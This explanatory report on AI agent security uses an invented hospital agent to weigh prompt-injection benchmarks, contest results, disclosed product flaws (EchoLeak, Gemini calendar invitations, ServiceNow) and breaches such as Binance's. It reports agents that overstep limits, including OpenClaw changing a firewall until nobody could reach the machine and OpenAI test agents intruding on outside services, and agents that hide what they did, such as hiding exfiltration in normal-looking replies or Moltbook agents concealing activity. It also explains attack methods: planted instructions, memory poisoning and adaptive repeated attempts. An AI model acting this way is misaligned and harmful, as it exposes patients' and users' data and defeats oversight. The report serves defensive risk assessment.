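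OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines, shows how much access individuals will grant. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), such an agent can work with local files, system commands, email, calendars, web services and other accounts, for which the user supplies the credentials. The invented hospital agent has nearly the same access, plus patient records.

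Estimates of how many copies of OpenClaw are exposed vary widely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found just over 900 gateways, the programs through which users reach the agent, open without a login and leaking keys, access tokens and past conversations. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks in late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 copies reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000, or about 3%, had known flaws that would let an intruder run commands. The second count includes any copy an outsider can contact, not just those open without a login. Both papers report other people's measurements, so their figures deserve less weight than the Fudan scan, whose method anyone can inspect.

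Users' complaints suggest that permissions are the main problem. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified 521 weaknesses described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Access problems, such as exposed interfaces and overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, and injection weaknesses 16.7%. These are shares of what people chose to report, and a user may notice that an agent has too much access but miss text planted to manipulate it.

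### Health-care breach totals

White also cites more than 700 health-care breaches and 180 million compromised records in the United States in 2024. The number of breaches is still accurate, but the number of records is now far too low. American health-care organisations must report any breach of unsecured patient information to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which publicly lists those that affect 500 people or more. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* puts the 2024 total at about 242.9 million people. The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025* (2026), from a publisher that sells privacy training, puts it at 289.8 million, based on the HHS list.

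The two totals differ mainly because the Office counts a breach in the year it ended, while the list counts it in the year it was reported. One ransomware attack, on the payments company Change Healthcare, accounts for about 192 million people in both totals, more than White's figure for the entire year.

The 2025 total has changed even more. TechTarget (2025) found just over 35 million people on the department's list near the end of that year. The figure had reached 61.6 million when Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* (2026) appeared in February, and by June it had more than doubled from there.

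| Year | Who counted, and when or how | Breaches of 500 or more people | People affected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | White, in June 2025 | over 700 | over 180 million |
| 2024 | HHS Office for Civil Rights, by year the breach ended | 663 | 242.9 million |
| 2024 | The HIPAA Journal, by year of report | about 740 | 289.8 million |
| 2025 | Healthcare Innovation, in February 2026 | not final | 61.6 million |
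| 2025 | The HIPAA Journal, in June 2026 | 772 | 139.7 million |

Much of the last increase came from Conduent, which does back-office work for health insurers and government agencies. It first reported that 42,616 people were affected and later raised the number to 62.2 million. In February, the number of breaches in 2025 also seemed to have fallen by 4.3%, but by June the 2025 count was the highest on record.

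Any total for 2026 is provisional. The HIPAA Journal (2026) counted 17.1 million people by March. In October, *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million* (Kovacs, 2026) reported a total for the Oracle Health attack far above earlier counts. Suppliers submitted 16% of the reports for 2024 but accounted for 85% of the people affected. *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that they were involved in 43% of breaches in the first half of 2026.

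All these totals count exposures rather than people. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit that collects breach notices, warns that its figures count a person once for every breach they appear in, and the health department's yearly sums do the same.

### What the registers leave out

An organisation that reports a breach to the health department picks one of five causes: hacking, unauthorised access or disclosure, theft, loss, or improper disposal. It also picks one main location for the data, such as a network server, email or paper. Neither list includes AI agents. If planted text led the invented hospital's agent to email out patient records, the hospital might report hacking as the cause and email as the location, and the entry would look like hundreds of others.

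Verizon's breach data has a similar gap. Verizon sorts more than 22,000 breaches, including 1,438 in health care, by seven kinds of action, such as malware and human error, but none is specific to agents. It also acknowledges that it often lacks the details of a case. Many organisations disclose even less to the public. In Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), which covers all industries, 34% of breaches had no stated cause.

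Some victims may not know whether an agent was involved. When the HHS Office for Civil Rights investigated breaches in 2024, it found organisations that reviewed no records of activity on their systems, or reviewed them only after an incident. The absence of agents from breach registers is therefore very weak evidence that intruders don't exploit them.

The registers are better evidence that criminals want patient records, though they measure that demand imperfectly. Hacking accounted for 81% of the large breaches in 2024 and 99% of the people affected. Other entries don't involve theft. For example, Blue Shield of California reported a breach affecting 4.7 million people in 2025 because tracking software on its websites had shared members' data with Google's advertising service.

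The entries also show how much intruders can take without an agent's help. Network servers were the main location of the breached data for 98% of the people affected in 2024, and electronic medical record systems for less than 1%. At Yale New Haven Health, which White mentions, intruders obtained data on about 5.6 million people without getting into the medical record system. Copies of patient data on ordinary servers are evidently enough for a very large theft, so keeping an agent out of the record system gives a hospital limited protection if the agent can still search those servers.

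### Hospital agents that exchange data

Because there is so little direct evidence from hospitals, some writers draw on how agents behave elsewhere. In *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, a correspondent's article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Athni (2026) draws lessons from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Athni reports that agents there repeated one another's false statements, hid activity from people and seemed to form hierarchies, but notes that human prompting and tampering may explain much of this behaviour.

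In the article, Athni argues for the hospital hazards by analogy and cites no hospital where any of them has happened. In the main example, one agent misreads an X-ray of a broken bone, and two others use the wrong label to assign rooms and staff. An attacker could exploit the same trust by planting an instruction in one agent, which would then influence every agent that relies on its output. Athni also suggests that a compromised agent could query neighbouring agents until they disclosed patient data, giving an intruder access to records that the first agent had no permission to open.

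According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a misconfigured database at Moltbook exposed the details of more than 32,000 registered agents, including their keys and private messages, without anyone having to trick an agent. The comparison with hospitals is also limited because few hospitals had similar systems to study. Athni describes semi-autonomous tools for scheduling and patient intake as increasingly common, but says that most medical AI with real autonomy was still in development or pilot projects in March 2026.

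## Researchers' attacks on agents: benchmark tests and demonstrations on products

With so little evidence from hospitals, the best figures on how often planted text works come from researchers who attack agents themselves. Some build a simulated workplace, attack the agent many times and count the successes, which gives a success rate under conditions the researchers chose. Others attack a product that people already use and report what they made it do. This proves that the attack can work on that product, but usually doesn't show how often it would.

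### How a benchmark test works

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, set the pattern for many later tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI models, published experiments with it in January 2025 and explains its design in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank, each with its own tools. Researchers give an agent a legitimate task and hide a malicious one in something the agent has to read to do it. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. In the invented hospital, the legitimate task might be to move an appointment, and the malicious one to email the day's patient list to an outside address.

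InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues released in 2024, divided attacks into those that harm the user directly and those that steal private data. An agent running on GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, followed the planted instructions in 24% of cases.

CAISI added malicious tasks closer to what an intruder would want. They included downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the best of its time at resisting such attacks, but CAISI still frequently got it to do each of these.

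Attacks succeeded 57% of the time across one group of five malicious tasks, but the rate varied widely between tasks. It was high for running a malicious script and low for a longer task in which the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note. The longer task gives the agent more steps at which to fail, but an intruder who can run a script on the machine may not need the agent for the rest.

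### Attacks written for the target

The strongest attack that researchers had written for earlier models succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time in the simulated office. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, practicing on some of the office tasks and testing on the others, and the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so an attacker would not need to know much about the workplace.

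A low score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it shows only that the model resists what other people tried on other models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an automated attacker that keeps revising its text, and reports that in November 2026 its strongest versions still succeeded against even the most robust models tested. The models included four versions of Google's Gemini, tested without the protections Google places around the model. The result therefore applies to the models alone, and the complete products would be harder to attack.

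### What the public contests found

Human attackers also adapt, and the security company Gray Swan recruited almost 2,000 of them for a contest to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Attempts to make an agent breach confidentiality, the kind of failure that would expose patient records, succeeded 7.8% of the time when the attacker addressed the agent directly and 29.8% of the time when the attacker planted text in something the agent read.

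A later contest tested only attacks that used planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Contestants could plant text in one place, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the reply.

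About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, or 8,648 in all. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that worked through tools, as the hospital's does, compared with 3.13% against agents that operated a screen and 2.51% against coding agents.

These rates count only attacks that the agent also concealed, so they are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the concealment test in roughly half of those, which gives the published 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that test in only 24% of the cases where it acted, so its published 0.5% implies that it acted in about 2% of attempts. Concealment makes the attack harder for a hospital to catch, but patient records that an agent emails out are exposed whether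 or not it discloses sending them.

The contest also favoured the attackers because they could see the whole conversation before they wrote anything and knew exactly which action to aim for. A stranger who emails a hospital has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the average includes many clumsy attempts. A few skilled people had a disproportionate share of the successes, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

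The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varied widely with the attacks used. In the contest, 0.5% of all attempts worked, though contestants found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. In a separate Gray Swan test using what The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong" attacks, the success rate was 4.7% for a single attempt.

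Companies whose models were in the contest helped sponsor it, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan hid the models' names, which should have kept contestants from singling out a company. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that contestants hijacked every model at least once and that more capable models were not always safer. Capability correlated weakly with resistance to attack, although within the Claude family the more capable models resisted better.

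*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contests through August 2026 and describes a new three-week contest against complete commercial agents.

### The newest models

Models released in 2026 do much better on these tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked across many models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The vendor's choice of model could therefore change a hospital's exposure more than tenfold, and a hospital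 that buys a finished agent may not know which model it contains.

Nearly all the remaining successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred in tasks where it operated a screen. In tool use, the setting closest to the invented scheduling agent, the attack success rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts. By contrast, in the contest a year earlier, almost every model was weakest in tool use.

The benchmark's attacks were not written for Fable 5.1, though. Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants had not attacked, because attackers tailor their text to the models they target, and those models then score worse. This makes the ranking fairer, but the results exclude the kind of effort that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

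Scores can also get worse when the benchmark changes. In July, Anthropic reported large gains in resistance for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The Decoder gave the model's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Opus 5 had also scored 0% across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own test of browser agents. But by a common statistical rule, no successes in 129 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129).

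OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar results. Resistance to planted text in the company's own test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from about 3.8% to 0.2%. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the model may do less well against attackers who work differently.

*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, found that planted text compromised 19.6% of attacked runs when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a fixed set of checks did. The difference comes only from the scoring method. No model openly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so most failed attacks produced no refusal that could have alerted the user.

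### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* reports an experiment that Lan and colleagues ran at eBay. Their agent automatically loaded a preview of any web page the user mentioned, including the page's title and description, which the user might never see. In each run, the user asked the agent to summarize a page that contained an instruction to send a secret key to the attacker's server. A program on that server recorded what arrived.

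The team tried four places for the instruction, two ways of delivering the page and two ways of sending the secret, with 30 runs of each combination. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have caused the contact. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked normal, so someone reading only the replies would have missed them.

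Splitting the secret across several messages made each one look less suspicious but gave the agent more chances to make a mistake. Attacks that sent the secret whole reached the server about 99% of the time, compared with about 77% for attacks that split it.

The 88% is not a reliable estimate for a modern hospital agent. The researchers gave the model the secret directly, with almost no instructions beyond how to use its tools, and tested only one small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They describe the set-up as intentionally favourable to the attacker. But their attack instructions were simple and undisguised, so they argue that more skilful attackers would do even better.

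*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested planted text in technical documents on five models and found that success rates varied widely by model. The average was 89.7% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, very close to the eBay result, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Planted text designed specifically to extract data succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 2% of the time.

Lan and colleagues suggested that better models might be more vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully may also do so with planted ones. Later results mostly contradict this. Developers have evidently trained models to follow their users more closely and strangers less. The finding that an agent's reply may not reveal what it did will probably hold longer than the 88% figure, because the reply and the actions are separate outputs and nothing forces them to agree. Small models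 also remain in use. A hospital might well run one on its own machines to keep patient data in the building, and its agent would then be much closer to the eBay one than to Fable 5.1.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker can usually try again at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

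1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as against a model that guards access and errs once in a hundred requests. At OpenAI's rate of 0.21%, the chance would be about 19%.

Published results for repeated attempts can be used to check the assumption that attempts are independent. The Decoder reports such results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports them for Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without added safeguards. The last column below shows the formula's result for the single-attempt rate.

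| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The formula is close for ten or fifteen attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success after a hundred, because an average mixes easy targets with hard ones. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are completely safe and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%. But after 100 attempts at each task, the attacker has succeeded in about 87% of the vulnerable half and none of the safe half. That is 43% overall, rather than the 63% the formula gives. CAISI saw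 the same effect when it repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, where the formula would give nearly 100%.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker needs only one task that works. In the coding test that VentureBeat describes, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, so repeated attempts would gain an attacker little against an agent that does similar work. But the attacker will probably get in if the agent's work resembles the screen-operating test, where the success rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt even with Anthropic's safeguards switched on.

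Blocking the attacker greatly lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. If each email has a 1% chance of working and the hospital blocks the sender after five, the attacker's total chance is only 4.9%. But the hospital has to notice the attack first, which is hard to do if it leaves no trace in the agent's replies. A blocked attacker can also open a new email account.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can adapt. Someone who fails 50 times with wording that works 1% of the time, then finds wording that works 5% of the time, has about a 92% chance of at least one success in the next 50 attempts. Contestants could watch each agent's response and adjust. With many real agents, an attacker wouldn't see the responses, but the hospital's scheduling agent answers its email, and each answer could help the attacker decide what to try next.

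The attacker need not target only one hospital. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, this would compromise one agent on average. But agents that run on the same model will tend to respond alike, so it is more realistic to expect that most such emails will compromise nobody and an occasional one will compromise many organisations at once. None of those organisations could have foreseen the danger from its own record of failed attempts.

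### Tests on medical agents

No published benchmark result shows how often planted text would make a hospital's scheduling agent reveal patient records. The closest work measures something slightly different.

*MPIB* (2026), a medical benchmark with 9,697 cases, covers tasks such as explaining a condition, choosing a dose and deciding how urgently a patient needs care. It scores whether planted text leads a model to give clinically harmful advice, but the model only answers questions and does not hold a hospital's records. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), on healthcare agents, names patient confidentiality and physical safety as what such attacks put at risk. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe gave some agents healthcare tools, but these agents' results are included in the 4.82% for tool use in general.

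*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) offers a closer comparison. It used AgentDojo's simulated bank to show that planted text could make an agent pass on personal data it had seen while doing its job. Agents were especially vulnerable in tasks that required looking data up, which is most of what the scheduling agent does. The models tested are now old, so the finding about which tasks are riskiest is more useful than the attack success rates.

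### OpenClaw and other complete agents

Most benchmarks test a model in a simple agent that the researchers wrote, but people who use agents at work run complete products with plugins, stored memory and access to the machine. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Ant Group and Tsinghua University, attacked one such product, OpenClaw, at each of five stages of an agent's work, from start-up to the final action.

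A malicious plugin took the place of a legitimate one, so an ordinary request produced output the attacker had chosen. Text on a web page replaced the user's task. A false rule that the researchers placed in the agent's memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions. A chain of commands, each harmless by itself, used up the computer's resources until it stopped working properly.

The memory attack is the most important of these for the hospital. If planted text can change what an agent remembers, one successful attack may affect every patient the agent deals with afterwards. Benchmarks generally start each attempt with a clean agent, so a success rate per attempt doesn't measure this effect.

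One of the cases involved no attacker. A user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check, and the agent changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the machine. Each step looked reasonable given the one before. An organisation that found the damage later could easily mistake it for an intrusion.

Deng and colleagues present these attacks as case studies and do not report success rates. They show that the attacks can work on OpenClaw, and the outcomes in their examples are mostly modest. They rely largely on other people's research for the more alarming possibilities, such as an intruder moving from the agent to other machines.

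Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, tested attacks on four complete agents: OpenClaw, Hermes, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They built 1,600 test cases around working email, banking, messaging and code-storage services, and used a program to check what had changed in those services. The average attack success rate was 93.9%.

That figure isn't comparable with the 0.1% for Fable 5.1, because the two come from different attacks. Here the attacker can plant text and also writes the user's messages, for up to ten turns, changing approach whenever the agent refuses. An intruder who had taken over an employee's account would be in a similar position. With control of the user's messages alone, the attacker succeeded 90.6% of the time, and the ability to plant text as well added only 3.3 percentage points.

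OpenClaw had the lowest attack success rate of the four agents, at 82.8%, when the attacker controlled only the user's messages. It also completed the fewest legitimate tasks, 58.0%, so part of its apparent resistance may be unreliability. The models behind the agents included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced. Even so, the result is a reason not to read the benchmark scores too broadly. Developers have trained models to distrust text from strangers, but an intruder who has a clerk's password looks to the agent like a legitimate user.

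### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Attacks on products that companies already use show whether the weakness also exists outside the laboratory. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's email and documents.

An outsider only had to send an employee an email. The employee did not need to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot could read the email along with other material and send private information to the outsider. That information could be anything Copilot had gathered to answer the question, which might include emails, files and chat messages.

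Microsoft rated the flaw critical. It fixed the flaw on its own servers before Aim Security published, so customers had nothing to install, and it said the flaw had affected no customers. EchoLeak had all three parts of Willison's trifecta in an ordinary office product: private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out. It also showed the *Silent Egress* pattern, in which the user asks for something harmless and sees nothing wrong, in software that large organisations were using.

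### Calendar invitations and Google's Gemini

Two months later, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, a set of attacks on Google's Gemini assistant. They planted text in calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini about the day's appointments, it read the planted text and could then act on it.

The researchers got Gemini to delete calendar entries, disclose details of the user's email and start a video call. In an apartment with connected equipment, they also got it to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler. They did not have to break into the boiler or the shutters, which contain no AI, because the user had already allowed Gemini to operate them.

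The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, months before they published. Google added defences, including asking users more often to confirm sensitive actions, and said that no criminals had used the attacks.

This demonstration is directly relevant to the scheduling agent, which must read invitations from people outside the hospital. But the researchers carried out the attack in a home, so it doesn't show that an invitation could do comparable harm in a hospital. That would depend on which equipment the hospital had connected to its agent, and the scheduling agent in the example controls only a rota server.

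### The ServiceNow flaw

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run help desks and other internal services, and they can add AI agents to it. In January 2026 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni disclosed a flaw that let an outsider impersonate any user with only that person's email address, bypassing both the password and the second login check.

As that user, the outsider could give orders to the organisation's agents. Costello showed that an agent would create a new account with administrator's rights, which an intruder could keep using after losing the original access. An administrator on such a system can typically read and change much of what the organisation stores there. ServiceNow had repaired its hosted systems in October 2025. It also supplied the fix to customers who run their own, and said it knew of no attack that had used the flaw.

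In this case, a fault in the login system let the attacker pose as an authorised user and obtain an administrator's account by making a few ordinary requests to the agent. The attack involved no planted text. A model with a perfect score on every planted-text benchmark would have behaved the same way, because the requests came through the channel it is supposed to obey.

None of the three vendors reported a victim, and all three had acted before the researchers went public. This is partly because researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor and wait, so a published demonstration normally describes a flaw that has already been fixed. A criminal who found one would have no reason to announce it. Neither the demonstrations nor the benchmarks therefore show how many people are carrying out real attacks on agents.

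## Breaches in which intruders used the victim's own AI tools

Several companies have disclosed breaches that happened through an AI tool they had built or connected to their accounts. In the largest, in October 2026, intruders stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. They used one of Binance's internal AI tools, but the company has said very little about what the tool did for them. In the other cases, intruders got in or data leaked through an AI supplier, and nobody had to trick a model.

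### The Binance theft

Binance (2026) published initial findings five days after the theft that traced the attack back to June. An engineer on the team that runs its wallets, whom the company calls Engineer A, wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He searched the web and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Apple computers. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) cites a person familiar with the incident who said the attackers had placed the tampered copy in an advertisement, so it appeared above the real one in the search results.

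Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed Engineer A's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what work he did and who worked with him.

In September the attackers approached Engineer B, whose profile on a recruitment site mentioned his work at Binance. The supposed recruiter arranged two interviews. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, describes how the first interviewer shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. The second posed as the chief executive of a company that did not exist. Near the end of that call, Engineer B received an "assignment" to download onto his work computer, which contained malicious code that ran while he was setting it up. Binance's security software missed the code, and the attackers then removed traces of how they had got in, according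 to Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*.

On 20 October, the attackers reached an internal AI tool from Engineer B's computer and used it to compromise two more computers. These belonged to Engineer A and to Engineer C, who wrote wallet software. On Engineer A's computer, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. Changing his credentials in June had not prevented this, because the token was on his computer in October.

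The attackers waited nine days before logging on to Engineer C's computer on 29 October, using Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and starting a malicious script. This gave them use of the signing service, the software that approves transfers out of Binance's wallets. The first money left at 20:05 UTC, and within four minutes five wallets had sent the attackers 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The attackers then took other currencies, including bitcoin that Greig values at $1.4 billion.

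An internal alert about the large transfers led to an investigation, and Binance suspended withdrawals. The theft continued because the attackers were working outside the normal withdrawal process and had given their own program partial control of one wallet. Binance had no ready procedure for revoking that control and had to develop one. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

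By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. The exchange covered the loss from its own funds and told Tuoi Tre News that no users had lost money (*Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist*, 2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group. North Korea denied involvement.

### What Binance has not disclosed

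Binance has not named the AI tool or explained what it was for, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was an agent that could act on other computers or a simpler assistant that answered questions about the company's code. Binance also has not said whose permissions the tool used or how the attackers used it against Engineers A and C. They might have typed requests into it, taken keys it held, or altered its software.

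Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods, a phrase that fits any of these. The press summaries also fit any of them, though they differ slightly. In Muncaster's version, the attackers used the tool to compromise the two computers. AsiaOne reported that they used Engineer B's computer "plus an internal AI tool", which could mean the tool played a smaller part.

Some coverage overstated the AI tool's role. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens with the claim that the hackers used an internal AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The article then correctly describes how the tool helped the attackers control two engineers' systems, and how they used stolen credentials to reach the wallets nine days later. The difference matters for judging how much damage an AI tool can do, because the attackers also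 needed a powerful token and a poorly protected signing service.

Muncaster reports that Binance rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. This is weak evidence that the tool could reach more than it should have, or that too many people could use it. Binance also rebuilt the wallet system and replaced the affected computers, so it may have rebuilt or replaced everything the attackers had touched.

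Nearly all of this comes from the victim, Binance, which has reasons to stress how skilful the attackers were. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, attributed the theft to a "months-long campaign" rather than one mistake. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra put more weight on ordinary controls, including what employees can download and run on a work laptop and what permissions they hold. Binance's first public notice, *Security Incident Update*, issued a few hours after the last transfer, pointed to an engineer's laptop and a service container. The account had expanded considerably by 3 November and could change again.

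Binance promised an independent review, and Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, names the reviewers as Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains. They had released no results by 26 November, when Tuoi Tre News reported on their appointment. Even a published review might not explain the AI tool, because Binance describes the work as an assessment of its infrastructure and possible weaknesses, and has already decided to withhold some technical details of the attack so that other criminals cannot use them.

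### What the AI tool added

Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the AI Binance itself was running, not any AI the hackers may have had. He considers every other step conventional: a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. None of those steps needed AI. Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious behaviour on video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to attacks that begin with a fake interview, though less obviously in making the claim about AI.

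A more sceptical reading is that the tool merely passed on an employee's permissions. Engineer B could use it, so whoever controlled his computer could too, just as they could read his email. On this reading, the breach was a familiar account takeover, and it matters little that one of his programs used a language model.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Segal's point is about where the AI was, and he does not claim that the attackers needed the model's judgement or skill. But the sceptical reading also has a gap, because an ordinary software engineer would not usually have the right to take control of colleagues' computers. If the AI tool had been limited to Engineer B's own permissions, it should not have been able to do so either, unless those permissions already let him affect what his colleagues ran, for example through a shared code repository.

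It seems more likely that the tool had its own access rights. Many companies run management software that can install updates on every employee's machine, and an AI tool with similar rights would have given the attackers a direct way to reach Engineers A and C. That would make it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The fault would then lie in the permissions, because an ordinary management program with the same rights and the same users would have been just as useful to the attackers.

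The model would have mattered more in two possible scenarios, though nothing Binance has published supports either. If Engineers A and C used the same tool, the attackers could have put text where the tool would read it, and the tool might have followed that text as instructions on the engineers' computers. A conventional program would have ignored the text. The attackers might also have asked the tool which colleagues worked on the wallets and where they kept their keys. They could have found such answers by searching the company's documents, but more slowly, and they already knew some of them from June.

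Agents can also do harm that nobody would expect from a conventional program with the same rights. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents intruded on outside services without an attacker directing them, in an incident that involved the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Binance has not indicated that its own tool acted independently in this way.

The Binance theft is a poor example of the speed that people often attribute to AI. At least 20 days passed between the infection of Engineer B's computer in September and the use of the AI tool, and another nine before the theft. Nguyen Le Thanh, the founder of Verichains, told Tuoi Tre News that with AI's help, movement between systems that once took weeks can take hours or even minutes. The step that involved the tool may have been very quick, but Binance has not said how long it took. The attackers were able to hold a stolen token for nine days without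 being caught, so they had little need to hurry.

It is also unclear whether the attackers needed the AI tool. It gave them both things they used on 29 October, Engineer C's computer and Engineer A's token. But they had infected Engineer A's previous computer in June using only an advertisement. Binance counted 57 suspected North Korean threats that it had stopped in 2026, and a group that persistent might well have found another way to reach the same two engineers.

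At least two safeguards might have stopped the theft at later steps, without any change to the AI tool. A token with narrower rights might not have let its holder deploy software that could reach the signing service, and a stricter signing service might have refused transfers that bypassed the normal process. Segal adds that, at an earlier step, Engineer B could have kept the attackers from reaching his work computer through the recruiter's code by running it on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that he could delete afterwards.

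For the invented hospital, the nearest parallel is an IT assistant that can run commands on staff computers. The scheduling agent can run commands on only one server. An intruder who controlled the agent could repeat the step of 20 October only if that server held keys to other machines or the hospital had given the agent's service account wider rights than its job required.

### Vercel and Context.ai

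In April 2026, an intruder breached Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers. According to Vercel's security bulletin, the intruder first compromised Context.ai, an outside company whose AI tool one Vercel employee used. The intruder used that access to take over the employee's Google work account, and through it reached some of Vercel's internal systems.

Once inside, the intruder could read some environment variables, settings where developers often keep keys to databases and other services. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive and stores it in a form that nobody can read back. The company said the intruder had reached unmarked variables and that it had no evidence of access to the protected ones. Customers who had left a working key unmarked had to replace it, because anyone who had copied it could try it on a system unrelated to Vercel or AI.

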